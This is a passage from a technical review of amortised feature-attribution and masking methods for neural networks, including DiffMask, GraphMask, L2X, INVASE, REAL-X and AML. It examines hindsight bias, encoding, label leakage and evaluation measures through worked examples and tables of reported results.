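The bottleneck kept many edges of the wrong colours, whereas erasure search kept too few edges but none of the wrong colours, so the bottleneck's low score does not mean that hindsight bias had returned. The bottleneck differs from GraphMask in its soft gates, random noise, information penalty and the cut-off that turns its scores into a mask. The noise may be one cause of the low score. The network adds up its incoming messages, so replacing an irrelevant message with noise can disturb the count, and the optimiser may keep the message to avoid the disturbance. A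 learned replacement value can be neutral.

Because Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed the look-ahead before testing the baseline, their results do not measure the harm look-ahead causes. Measuring it would require comparing two predictors with the same gates, penalty and training data, one of which also reads later layers. Neither they nor De Cao and colleagues report such a test, so the case against look-ahead is supported only by the argument.

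### Whether the model "knows" a word is removable

De Cao and colleagues give another reason to limit what the predictor reads. They say that DiffMask reveals whether the network "knows" at a given layer which tokens it can disregard, and they compare their classifiers with probing classifiers. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes these as separate classifiers trained to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations at one layer.

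High probe accuracy means that the property is decodable from the activations, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it, but this doesn't show that the model uses the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with a property that was random noise with respect to the model's task and so could not help the model. Probes still recovered it well above chance at every probe size tested, from 10 to 1,000 units in one or two layers, so limiting the probe's size did not solve the problem.

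The same objection applies to DiffMask. Suppose again that a classifier reads the running tally in a recurrent state and computes that the second 8 does not change the running answer. The state contains enough information to compute this, but the model may never do so. It may add 1 for the second 8, as it did for the first. In that case, only the classifier has computed that the digit is removable.

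DiffMask has one advantage over an ordinary probe, which learns from labels and never changes the model's computation. DiffMask's classifiers learn without removability labels, from what happens to the output when the model runs on the masked input, so a successful mask shows that the model can do without the removed words. But erasure search provides the same evidence. Being able to decode a word's removability at layer ℓ does not show that the model had stopped using the word by then.

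It is also unclear why a word is kept. The hidden states may lack the information needed to rule it out, or the classifier may have failed to extract that information. De Cao and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that, after about 13 to 16 layers, their classifiers could predict from the hidden states that removing the hotel name would leave the question-answering model's answer unchanged. This is narrower than their own claim that the model takes 13 to 16 layers to "realize" that the name is irrelevant.

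One control would be to train the same mask predictor on the hidden states of a different language model while still masking the inputs of the original one. If the new predictor removed the same words at the same depths, the results would show what can be inferred from the text rather than what the original model had computed.

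## How a mask predictor can encode the answer

DiffMask and GraphMask run a frozen model on the masked input. Other methods train a second network to read the masked input, together with the network that chooses the mask. The two networks can then develop a code in which the choice of features conveys the answer, whatever those features contain. This fault is called encoding. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that it affects two popular methods, L2X and INVASE.

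### Training the selector and the reader together

A jointly trained method has a selector g, which takes the full input and outputs a mask, and a reader r, which receives only the masked input x̂ and predicts the target y. The target may be the true label or the output of a model that someone wants to explain. Training adjusts both networks to

maximise E[log r(y | x̂) − λ·R(z)]

where E averages over the data and the random masks, and the penalty R grows with the number of features kept. DiffMask's objective looks similar, but there the network that receives x̂ is the frozen model f.

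L2X, which Chen, Song and colleagues introduced in 2018, sets a limit of k features in advance instead of using a penalty. It makes k soft random picks from the features, with chances that the selector controls, and each gate takes the highest value it received in any pick. The replacement value is 0:

L2X: maximise E[log r(y | z ⊙ x)], with at most k features kept

INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar introduced in 2019, gives each feature its own probability of being kept and penalises the number kept:

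INVASE: maximise E[log r(y | x̂) − log c(y | x) − λ‖z‖₀]

Here c is a third network, which predicts y from the full input. Its term makes the gradient estimates less noisy. The term does not depend on the mask or the reader, so it does not change which masks are best.

### A code in the position of one pixel

In a simple example, each input is a strip of four pixels, each white (1) or black (0). The two outer pixels are always white. The class is "same" if the two inner pixels match and "different" otherwise, and all four combinations of inner pixels are equally common. The replacement value b is neither 0 nor 1.

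| Strip | Class | What the selector keeps | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 1 | same | pixel 1 | 1 *b* *b* *b* |
| 1 1 1 1 | same | pixel 1 | 1 *b* *b* *b* |
| 1 0 1 1 | different | pixel 4 | *b* *b* *b* 1 |
| 1 1 0 1 | different | pixel 4 | *b* *b* *b* 1 |

The reader can learn to output "same" whenever pixel 1 is present and "different" whenever pixel 4 is. Its output is then always correct, because the selector has already classified the input and encoded the result in its choice of pixel. The white outer pixel itself is not evidence for either answer.

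With a penalty of λ per pixel, this code scores −λ. Keeping the two inner pixels also gives perfect accuracy but scores −2λ, so joint training favours the code for any positive λ. Keeping pixel 1 for "same" and no pixels for "different" scores higher still, averaging −λ/2.

Jethani and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the input fully determines the class, and there are no more classes than features, the best jointly trained solution keeps at most one feature. The proof works by counting masks. An image with 784 pixels has 785 masks that keep at most one pixel and 307,721 that keep at most two. The model that receives the masked image can attach a different output to each mask, so the choice of mask can convey uncertainty as well as a class. A probability rounded to the nearest percent has 101 possible values, so a mask that keeps a single pixel can encode it. The theorem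 describes the optimum, which training may not reach.

A selection can also convey part of the answer while the kept features supply the rest. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines what to examine next. Heart imaging best predicts whether the patient will die if troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more informative if it is normal. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the relevant scan and keep only that scan. The reader infers from the type of scan whether troponin was normal, so the explanation never includes troponin, even though it matters for every patient. Jethani and colleagues call such inputs control flow features and prove that the best jointly trained solution omits them.

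### A reader that cannot learn the code

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X. They train a separate evaluator on inputs in which each feature is kept or removed by a coin toss. These masks are independent of the class, so the evaluator can learn only from the values of the kept features. With perfect training, it outputs the probability of y given those values. For the strip with only pixel 1 visible, that probability is 0.5. They then run the evaluator on the selector's masks and check whether its accuracy falls.

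Two older checks are less reliable. Running the original model on the masked inputs gives it inputs unlike its training data. ROAR, a test from 2019, avoids this by retraining a network on the masked inputs, but the new network can learn the mask predictor's code, just as the first reader did.

REAL-X, their alternative to L2X and INVASE, applies the same idea during training:

selector: maximise E[log r(y | x̂) − λ‖z‖₀], with masks from the selector

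reader: maximise E[log r(y | x̂)], with masks from coin tosses

The selector still learns from the reader's output, but the reader never trains on the selector's masks. In the strip example, keeping one outer pixel now scores log 0.5 − λ ≈ −0.69 − λ, which is worse than the −0.69 for keeping nothing. Keeping both inner pixels scores −2λ. The best mask therefore keeps the two inner pixels when λ is below about 0.35 and is empty when λ is above that.

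### Codes in trained networks

Jethani and colleagues tested the methods on three artificial datasets with 11 random features. The sign of the 11th feature decides which of two rules generates the label. They included a control, BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimiser and penalty but trains the reader jointly with the mask predictor. Each cell gives percentages for the three datasets.

| Method | Inputs for which it kept the 11th feature | Relevant features found | Kept features that were irrelevant |
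|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100, 100, 100 | 98, 97, 94 | 11, 6, 3 |
| BASE-X | 35, 25, 27 | 85, 76, 84 | 1, 2, 1 |
| INVASE | 41, 47, 38 | 81, 80, 86 | 1, 3, 1 |
| L2X | 24, 31, 62 | 79, 81, 81 | 22, 20, 19 |

Comparing REAL-X with BASE-X isolates the effect of the reader's training, which accounts for most of the difference in how often the 11th feature was kept. However, REAL-X kept more irrelevant features. The joint methods sometimes kept the 11th feature despite the theorem, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to incomplete optimisation in INVASE and the lack of a penalty in L2X.

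Encoding does not explain all of L2X's errors. About a fifth of the features it kept were irrelevant, compared with about 3% or less for INVASE and BASE-X, which also train the reader jointly.

The next test used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A network that received the whole image classified 97.8% correctly.

| Method | Accuracy with its own reader | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
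| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

L2X kept a single pixel per image, yet the digit was still identified correctly 96% of the time. One pixel's value cannot distinguish ten digits that accurately, so most of the information must have come from the pixel's position. When EVAL-X classified the images from the same pixels, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. BASE-X used a similar code for some digits, marking 1s and 7s by keeping a few pixels or none.

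The drops for BASE-X and INVASE are harder to interpret. The evaluator was trained on masks drawn by coin toss, which keep about 392 of 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 300. Some of its errors may therefore come from unfamiliarity with very sparse masks rather than from masks that encode the answer. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separate networks, one for each subset of 11 features, and found only small differences. But with 11 features, random training masks cover every subset many times over, which is impossible with 784 pixels.

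On chest X-rays, the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones, with about equal numbers of each. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own reader to 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29. These rankings measure plausibility, but they are consistent with the accuracy figures, since a mask can encode the answer without showing the heart.

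### Hiding the mask from the reader

The code in the strip works because the reader can see which pixels are missing. In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) remove this clue by filling the gaps with plausible values. They treat the mask as a hidden variable in a statistical model and fit the model by maximum likelihood. They show that L2X, INVASE and REAL-X are special cases of this model that differ in how they draw masks, limit the number of features and fill the gaps.

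Their own version draws the missing features at random from an estimate of their distribution given the kept ones, and averages the reader's predictions over many draws. In the strip example, the outer pixels are always filled in white and the inner ones at random. The reader receives a complete strip that doesn't show whether the selector kept pixel 1 or pixel 4, so the code fails even when both networks train together. This protection depends on realistic fills, because a reader could learn to detect artificial ones.

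Senetaire and colleagues also criticise how REAL-X fills in masked features. Jethani and colleagues recommend a constant outside the range of real feature values but, according to Senetaire and colleagues, used 0, which lies inside that range, in all their experiments. When Senetaire and colleagues tried constants from −10 to 9, accuracy and selection quality both dropped sharply for constants below −1 or above 1. The recommended choice seems to work worse, probably because the reader has trouble learning such an abrupt function.

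A harder test placed a handwritten digit beside a picture of clothing, in random order, and used the digit as the label, so any pixel the selector kept from the clothing was an error. When the selector kept about 10% of the pixels, random fills led to fewer of these errors than a constant of 0 or REAL-X's approach. In smile detection on photographs of faces, random fills did about as well as constants. Neither test measures encoding directly, since a selector can keep the wrong pixels for other reasons.

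These experiments trained the selector and the reader from scratch to predict the label, so the masks explain those two networks. Senetaire and colleagues distinguish two ways to explain an existing model: training the reader to imitate it, or using the frozen model as the reader. An imitation can reproduce the model's outputs by different means, so a mask that explains the imitation well may be unfaithful to the original.

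### Selectors for a frozen model

The charge does not apply in its original form to DiffMask, GraphMask or the image predictor of Dabkowski and Gal, because their models are frozen and cannot learn a code. But a frozen model still gives some output for every masked input. If it outputs "same" for 1 *b* *b* *b* and "different" for *b* *b* *b* 1, a selector can find these responses and use them as a ready-made code. Amortisation would then turn these accidental responses into a rule that works across the whole dataset.

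The MNIST results roughly show the size of this effect. REAL-X's reader and the EVAL-X evaluator are both trained on coin-toss masks in the same way, so with perfect training they would agree on every mask. Yet REAL-X's masks reached 93.8% accuracy with its own reader and 86.7% with the evaluator, likely because the selector learned to exploit errors peculiar to its own reader, even though the reader never adapted to the selector. Jethani and colleagues found that REAL-X performed similarly when they finished training the reader before starting on the selector. The gap of 7 points is still far smaller than L2X's gap of about 85.

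DiffMask and GraphMask train their replacement values together with the mask predictor, so a frozen model's response to the same masked input can still change during training. A shared vector b cannot carry the answer for each input, but it can shift how the model responds to fragments, and joint training could push b towards values that make it easier for the mask predictor to encode the answer.

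Limiting the predictor's input may be the best protection, because a predictor can encode the answer in its mask only if it can compute the answer from that input. In the coloured-edge task, GraphMask's predictor receives the query and the colour of one edge, which are not enough to determine the answer. Its near-perfect score also means that it keeps almost no irrelevant edges that could serve as signals. A DiffMask classifier near the top of BERT lacks this protection because its input contains a nearly finished prediction.

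Dabkowski and Gal's predictor receives the class as an input, so it could encode the class in the mask, but the deletion part of its objective discourages this. A mask that kept only one meaningless pixel would be penalised because the whole object would remain visible in the rest of the image.

### Leaking the label through the choice of features

A selection can reveal the label even without a trained selector. Many attribution methods explain one chosen class at a time, including SHAP and LIME, which explain each input separately. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) show in *Don't be fooled* that when the chosen class is the true label, the highest-ranked features can predict the label better than the full input does. They call this label leakage.

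Suppose that 80% of all reviews containing "superb" are positive, 80% of all reviews containing "dull" are negative, and reviews containing both words are positive half the time. Given the full text of a review with both words, the true label has a probability of 0.5, for a log-likelihood of −0.69. A method that has access to the label can keep only the word that agrees with it. This raises the probability to 0.8 and the log-likelihood to −0.22, although the method has only removed information.

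Jethani and colleagues prove that a method without access to the true label cannot gain in this way on average. Using the model's predicted class instead therefore solves the problem across the dataset. For individual inputs, the explanation can still make the predicted class look more likely than the model predicted, because it hides the evidence against that class. In their example, a patient has a predicted mortality risk of 52%, and a clinician who reads only the highlighted parts of the notes misses the evidence that the patient will survive.

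Their remedy is to compare the whole output distribution before and after removal. SHAP-KL, for instance, computes Shapley values with this measure of how good a set S of features is:

value of S = −KL(output on the full input ‖ output with only S kept)

A set that makes the model too confident now scores badly. DiffMask and GraphMask also use a divergence, so their tolerance limits how overconfident the model can become.

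They compared ten methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. With the true label as the chosen class, many of the class-dependent methods predicted the label better from a subset of features than from the full input. Errors in the evaluator could also produce this result, but SHAP-KL provably cannot leak on average, so any excess in its score must come from such errors, and its excess was smaller than theirs. With the predicted class, no method was consistently best. Methods that compare whole distributions scored best on the recordings and photographs, while LIME and a variant of SHAP scored best on the notes.

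### A formal definition of encoding

The strip, the troponin test and the mixed reviews all involve a selection that gives away more than the selected values do. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a definition. A selection rule is encoding if, for some set S of features with values x_S,

P(y | x_S, and the rule selected S) ≠ P(y | x_S)

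In the strip example, seeing that pixel 1 is white leaves the probability of "same" at 0.5. Also learning that the selector chose to keep pixel 1 raises that probability to 1, so the rule is encoding. A rule that always keeps the two inner pixels is not encoding, because its choice never varies and so carries no information. Puli and colleagues show that a non-encoding explanation contains all the informative inputs used to produce it.

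*Demystifying Encoding*, an earlier version of the work by Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, distinguishes two standards for an evaluation score. A weak detector gives its best possible score only to non-encoding explanations. A strong detector also never ranks an encoding explanation above a non-encoding one. The paper proves that EVAL-X meets only the weaker standard.

The task of deciding whether a sequence of seven random digits has more 8s than 1s shows why. The erasure rule keeps the first 8 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. This rule is encoding, because an 8 in a known position makes yes only 70% likely, while the decision to keep it makes yes certain. But a perfectly trained EVAL-X evaluator would classify every sequence correctly, because yes is more likely when it receives a single 8, and no is more likely, at 68%, when it receives nothing. The erasure rule's average log-likelihood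 is −0.38, compared with −0.58 for a non-encoding rule that always keeps the first digit. EVAL-X therefore ranks the encoding rule higher, although keeping all seven digits gets the best possible score, 0.

In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR and another existing score, FRESH, also fail to rank non-encoding explanations first. They develop a score that does, STRIPE-X, and use it to examine explanations that a large language model wrote for the sentiment of film reviews. They found that these explanations were encoding even though the prompt asked the model to avoid encoding.

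### Encoding and hindsight bias

Per-instance masks can encode the answer, even though the runs share nothing between inputs and so cannot develop a code through training. Erasure search trains nothing, yet it produces the rule in the last example, which is encoding by the formal definition. This is possible because the optimiser already has access to the prediction it has to reproduce. The frozen model does not need to decode anything, since a single 8 is good evidence for answering yes. But a person comparing many such masks could learn to read the answer from the selection.

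Hindsight bias instead concerns whether the mask leaves out features that the model used. The table compares the two faults for the strip and for the sequence 8 8 3 1 8 1 5, assuming random digits in the positions the mask hides.

| What the rule keeps | Probability of the answer from the kept values | Probability once the rule's choice is known | Used features left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| one outer pixel of the strip | 0.50 | 1 | both inner pixels |
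| the first 8 | 0.70 | 1 | two 8s and two 1s |
| every 8 and every 1 | 0.83 | 1 | none |
| all seven digits | 1 | 1 | none |

The third row contains the mask that De Cao et al. and Schlichtkrull et al. would count as correct. It has no hindsight bias, but it is encoding under the definition, because the decision to hide the other digits reveals that none of them is a 1, which the values of the five kept digits do not reveal. An explanation can therefore be encoding and still identify every digit that the model counted, so a test for encoding cannot replace a test for faithfulness.

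Removing the code does not eliminate hindsight bias either. Suppose REAL-X explains the same sequence with a perfectly trained reader, which has learned no code, and λ = 0.05, one of the values its developers used. A mask that keeps one 8 scores −0.41, two 8s score −0.16 and all three score −0.15, so the best mask keeps the three 8s and leaves out both 1s. Adding either 1 would lower the probability of yes and increase the penalty by 0.05.

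## Approximation error and methods that combine the two

Many amortised explainers predict Shapley values or similar scores instead of masks. These scores have an exact value for each input, so any difference between the prediction and that value is an error. A predicted mask that differs from the best mask optimised for that input alone is not necessarily wrong, because the optimised mask may leave out features that the model used.

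In the sequence 8 8 3 1 8 1 5, the exact Shapley value of each 1 is −0.3, so a predictor that outputs −0.2 is wrong by 0.1. The best per-instance mask gives each 1 a gate of 0. A mask predictor that opens both gates misses that optimum, but it identifies two digits that the model counted.

In *Efficient XAI Techniques*, a survey of faster explanation methods, Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023) warn that amortised explainers may sacrifice quality because they learn a general pattern instead of focusing on one input. In their comparison on census data, a trained predictor of Shapley values took 0.00015 seconds per input and had an error of 0.007, while a sampling method that ran separately for each input took 0.99 seconds and had an error of 0.0021. Their warning is sound for scores with an exact definition, but for masks, focusing on one input causes hindsight bias.

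### Training on noisy estimates

Exact Shapley values are too expensive to compute for a whole training set. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, train the predictor on cheap, noisy estimates instead. Let a(x) be the exact scores for input x and ã(x) an estimate that is correct on average. The training loss for a predictor g then splits into two parts:

E‖g(x) − ã(x)‖² = E‖g(x) − a(x)‖² + variance of the estimates

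The variance does not depend on g, so the predictor that minimises the loss on noisy estimates also minimises the error on the exact scores.

In the digits example, adding the digits to a blank input in one random order gives a rough estimate of each digit's Shapley value. The estimate for the first 8 is 1 if adding that digit changes the answer to yes, which happens with probability 8/15, and 0 otherwise. A predictor that outputs c for this digit has an average squared error of (c − 8/15)² + 0.249. This error is smallest when c is 8/15, the exact Shapley value, although no single estimate equals it.

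Training on biased estimates, which are wrong on average, leaves an error that more training can't remove. Covert and colleagues show that this error equals the average squared bias when the loss on those estimates reaches its minimum. Consistent with this, a predictor they trained on estimates from SGD-Shapley, a method with a known bias, did poorly. Variance in the estimates only slows learning. For a linear predictor, they prove a bound on the error that rises with the variance and falls in proportion to the number of training steps, so longer training can make up for noisier estimates.

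By the same reasoning, training a predictor to imitate per-instance masks would not remove hindsight bias. Suppose repeated runs on the sequence keep each of the three 8s equally often. The average mask then has a gate of 1/3 for each 8 and 0 for both 1s. A predictor trained on these masks would average out the arbitrary choice among the 8s but still omit the 1s, because every training mask omits them.

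Covert and colleagues tested their method on photographs divided into 196 patches, using labels from KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from sampled subsets of features. They treated estimates from a million samples per image as exact. Even with labels from only 512 samples per image, the predictor was much more accurate than its labels. Its error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, although its labels used about a tenth as many.

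They also compared the two approaches with equal computation. KernelSHAP used 2,440 samples per image, while the amortised predictor used 2,257 and the remaining computation went to training. The predictor had lower error at every dataset size they tried, from 250 to 10,000 images, and its advantage grew with the dataset. The gains were harder to obtain for LIME and for Banzhaf values, which are related to Shapley values, because the scale of these scores varies between inputs.

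The method also works for data valuation, which scores each training example by its effect on a model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with five samples per example, the raw estimates correlated with the reference values at 0.58, and the predictor's outputs correlated with them at 0.81.

A predictor can also learn without estimates, by minimising an objective whose solution is the desired score. Mask predictors learn this way too. Covert and colleagues prove that if the objective is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards from a single minimum in every direction, then

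(α/2)·error ≤ amortisation gap ≤ (β/2)·error

Here the error is the average squared distance from the exact scores, and α and β measure the least and greatest curvature. A gap of zero then means every prediction is exact. The lower limit becomes less useful for Shapley values as the number of features grows, because α shrinks towards zero. This limit does not apply to masks, whose objective can have several minima. Each of the three 8s alone is an optimal mask, so two mask predictors could both have a gap of zero and return masks with no digit in common.

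### Finding the inputs that a predictor serves badly

A low average error can hide large errors on some inputs. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives the example of a pizza review that a model classified as negative. The reference explanation included "not amazing", but the amortised explainer highlighted "Better than" instead.

One method predicts which inputs will get poor explanations and spends extra computation on those. It has two warning scores. The first is how much the explainer's outputs vary when it is trained 20 times from different random starts. The second is a separate network's prediction of the squared distance between the explainer's output and a sampled estimate of the Shapley values. The user chooses what share of inputs keep the amortised explanation unchanged.

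The table gives mean squared errors when that share is half. The figures for the selected half are upper limits from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, and the last column follows from the other two.

| Dataset | All inputs | Half selected as reliable | Remaining half, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| News popularity | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
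| Toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

The warning scores separated good explanations from bad ones well on census income and toxic text, but only modestly on news popularity. On the two text datasets, the score from the separate network was almost as good as sorting the inputs by their true error.

For the remaining inputs, the method does not discard the amortised explanation but combines it with a new sampled estimate:

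final scores = λ·(amortised scores) + (1 − λ)·(sampled scores)

If the amortised scores have a mean squared error of A, the sampled scores have an error of V, and the two errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the amortised scores is λ = V/(A + V), which gives a combined error of AV/(A + V). With A = 0.02 and V = 0.08, the weight is 0.8 and the combined error is 0.016. Using only the sampled scores would raise the error from 0.02 to 0.08. Monteiro Paes and colleagues fit the weight on separate data, for groups of inputs with similar warning scores. On news popularity and toxic text, the sampled estimates were worse than the amortised ones, so replacing the amortised scores raised the error, while combining the two lowered it.

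The method most improved the explainer's worst explanations. When 20% of the Yelp reviews received a combined explanation, the worst 4% of explanations ranked the words more accurately than the worst 10% had before.

The warning scores can be wrong. If all twenty explainers make the same mistake, the variation between them does not reveal it. The separate network learns to predict how far an explanation is from a noisy sampled estimate. That distance includes the estimate's own noise, so the network can flag an input whose explanation is accurate but whose sampled estimate is unreliable.

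Applying this correction to masks could make them worse. If the reference were the best mask optimised separately for each input, the method would flag inputs where the predictor kept many features that erasure search drops. Averaging the correct mask for 8 8 3 1 8 1 5 with a mask that keeps one 8 would halve the gates of both 1s, even though the model counted them.

### Fine-tuning a mask predictor on one input

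AML, the method of Barkan, Toib and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Explainability via Attributive Masking Learning*, trains a mask predictor over a dataset and can then continue training it on the single input that needs an explanation. Both phases minimise the same objective:

J = λ₁·CE[f(x), f(x̂)] − λ₂·log(1 − f_c(x̃)) − λ₃·mean[log(1 − zᵢ)]

CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the output on the masked text x̂ matches the original output. The second term is low when the inverted mask, which hides the important words, lowers the probability of the predicted class c. The third term favours small gates. The replacement value is the embedding of the model's mask token, or of its unknown-word token if the model has none.

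About 1,000 texts were enough to train the predictor. Fine-tuning then changes the predictor's weights to lower J for one text and keeps the mask that scores best on a chosen measure. In a test with RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, producing a mask took 0.01 seconds without fine-tuning and about 1.5 seconds with it.

The table shows some of the results. Sufficiency here is the fall in the predicted class's probability when only the top-ranked 20% of tokens are kept (lower is better), and comprehensiveness is the fall when those tokens are removed (higher is better). Each cell gives the score without fine-tuning, then with it.

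| Model and task | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, sentiment of short texts | 0.236, 0.006 | 0.235, 0.576 |
| BERT, sentiment of long film reviews | 0.029, −0.006 | 0.611, 0.808 |
| DistilBERT, emotion | 0.069, 0.005 | 0.572, 0.707 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment of short texts | 0.093, 0.019 | 0.091, 0.135 |
| Mistral 7B, emotion | 0.545, 0.263 | 0.334, 0.614 |

Fine-tuning improved every score in the table, often by a lot. For RoBERTa on short texts, the predictor alone had a worse sufficiency score than eight of the ten other methods tested, but after fine-tuning it had the best. Barkan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is important and effective.

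### Better scores or a return to erasure

The digits example shows why these scores are not enough to determine whether the explanations improved. Suppose again that the probability of yes is σ(tally), so the original probability for 8 8 3 1 8 1 5 is 0.73. The table gives the scores for three whole masks.

| Digits kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
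| one 8 | 0 | 0.23 |
| three 8s | −0.22 | 0.61 |
| three 8s and two 1s | 0 | 0.23 |

The last mask is the correct one, but it only ties with the mask that keeps a single 8. The mask that keeps all the 8s and omits both 1s scores better than the correct mask on both measures. An optimiser that improves these scores will therefore move away from the correct mask.

AML's objective also favours the wrong mask. With equal weights, its first two terms add up to 0.98 for a mask that keeps two 8s and 1.28 for the correct mask, and the size penalty also favours the smaller mask. Training over many texts might prevent this if the predictor had limited information, but AML's predictor reads the whole text and the model's final output, so it could learn to omit opposing evidence even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then removes the remaining constraint that other texts place on the mask.

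A negative sufficiency score means the model was more confident with a fifth of the tokens than with the full text. Fine-tuned AML averaged a negative score in 7 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model that Barkan and colleagues tested with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Dropping evidence against the prediction would produce such scores, but the model responding oddly to fragments of text could also produce them.

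The choice of mask also makes the comparison less informative. AML tunes its objective separately for each dataset and measure, then keeps the fine-tuned mask that scores best on the reported measure. One prediction can therefore have a different explanation for each measure, even though the model computed it only once.

Overlap with human annotations, which tests only plausibility, barely changed. F1 rose from 0.110 to 0.118 on film reviews. Fine-tuning did not change the ranking of the tokens in any of the six example texts that Barkan and colleagues print. Both measures depend only on that ranking, so fine-tuning must have changed it for many other texts, but the examples do not show how.

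Some of the improvement is probably real. A predictor trained on 1,000 texts will score some words wrongly, and a comprehensiveness of 0.235 suggests that it often ranked words highly that had little effect on the output. Fine-tuning can correct such mistakes. Its higher scores are good evidence that the top-ranked words influence the prediction, but weak evidence that the model did not use the other words. A task with known correct masks could show how much of the improvement is real, but Barkan and colleagues do not report one.

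### One mask for a whole task

Matryoshka Attribution, a method by Arora and colleagues, ranks a language model's internal components by learning one set of scores for a whole task. Raising the budget k opens every gate further, so the components kept at a small budget are also kept at a larger one. Older methods for learning masks need a separate training run for each mask size. Arora and colleagues found that training two such methods at many sizes took about 50 times as much computation and gave worse results.

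A shared mask offers some protection against hindsight bias. Suppose one component of the digit-counting model counts the 8s and another counts the 1s. On 8 8 3 1 8 1 5, a mask that blanks the second component still gives yes. The method instead replaces a component's output with its output on a second input that has a different answer. If that input has three 1s, the tally of 8s minus 1s becomes 3 − 3 = 0 and the answer changes to no, so the mask must keep the component. If it has only one 1, the tally rises to 2 and the component seems unnecessary. Training a shared mask over many pairs averages these cases, whereas a mask fitted to one pair could depend on which second input the researcher chose.

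The method's score of 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, against 1.95 for the runner-up, mostly reflects its performance with large masks. The score is the area under a curve that plots how strongly the masked model prefers the correct answer as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. About 80% of the horizontal axis covers masks that keep at least a fifth of the components. A random ranking scores about 0.25.

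Arora and colleagues' second measure, compactness, gives more weight to small masks. On this measure, their method beat integrated gradients for some kinds of component and was slightly behind for others. Drawing small budgets more often during training put the method ahead, but lowered its score on the main measure.

All the method's scores start at 0, so every gate has the same value, k divided by the number of components. The first step of plain gradient descent, averaged over random budgets, gives a version of integrated gradients. Later steps adjust the ranking to lower the loss, which for the benchmark means a stronger preference for the correct answer.

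The rankings also transferred between some related tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the rankings for subtraction, addition and calculations with months all placed the same two attention heads near the top. This suggests that the ranking doesn't just reflect peculiarities of one dataset. To explain individual inputs, Arora and colleagues suggest training a network to predict scores for each example. Such a network would be a mask predictor, and its protection against erasure would again depend on what it receives as input.

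### Choosing a method and checking for erasure

The choice depends on the question that the explanation has to answer.

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Which features are enough for this prediction? | a separate mask for the input |
| What is the Shapley value of each feature, for many inputs? | a predictor trained on unbiased estimates, with extra sampling for doubtful inputs |
| Which features did the model use? | a mask predictor with limited information, or a method that does not search for a smallest set |
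| Which components does the model need for a task? | one mask for the whole task |

Anyone who uses a mask to argue that a model did not use a feature should check for erasure first. Four checks cover the main faults:

1. Plant a counting task. Train a model of the same kind to decide which of two symbols is more common, then explain it with the same gates, penalty and tolerance. Avoid a model that outputs the exact count, which can hide the problem. Measure recall separately for symbols that support the answer and symbols that oppose it. A mask with all three 8s and neither 1 has an F1 score of 75%, but its recall for opposing evidence is zero.

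2. Restart the optimisation several times, or train the mask predictor from several random seeds. If the masks reach similar objective values but share few features, none of them has a special claim to be the explanation. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every run may omit the same opposing features.

3. Use a replacement value that is fixed or learned from many inputs, never one fitted to the input under study. Run the model on an input made entirely of that value. If the output is already within the tolerance, the empty mask passes and the test reveals nothing about that input. Repeat the explanation with a second replacement value to see whether the mask depends on the choice.

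4. Test inputs outside the training data. Check the divergence for each one, because training a mask predictor limits only the average. Ordinary held-out inputs are not enough, since a rule that reproduces erasure can work on all of them. Edit the full input and make the same edit to the masked one. Changing the 3 in 8 8 3 1 8 1 5 to a 1 changes the model's answer to no. If the mask keeps only the 8s, the edited masked input still gives yes, which exposes the missing 1s. With the correct mask, both answers change.

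If a mask predictor fails on a particular input, fine-tuning it on that input may improve the scores by reintroducing erasure. Integrated gradients or sampled Shapley values are a safer fallback, because neither favours a small set of features.
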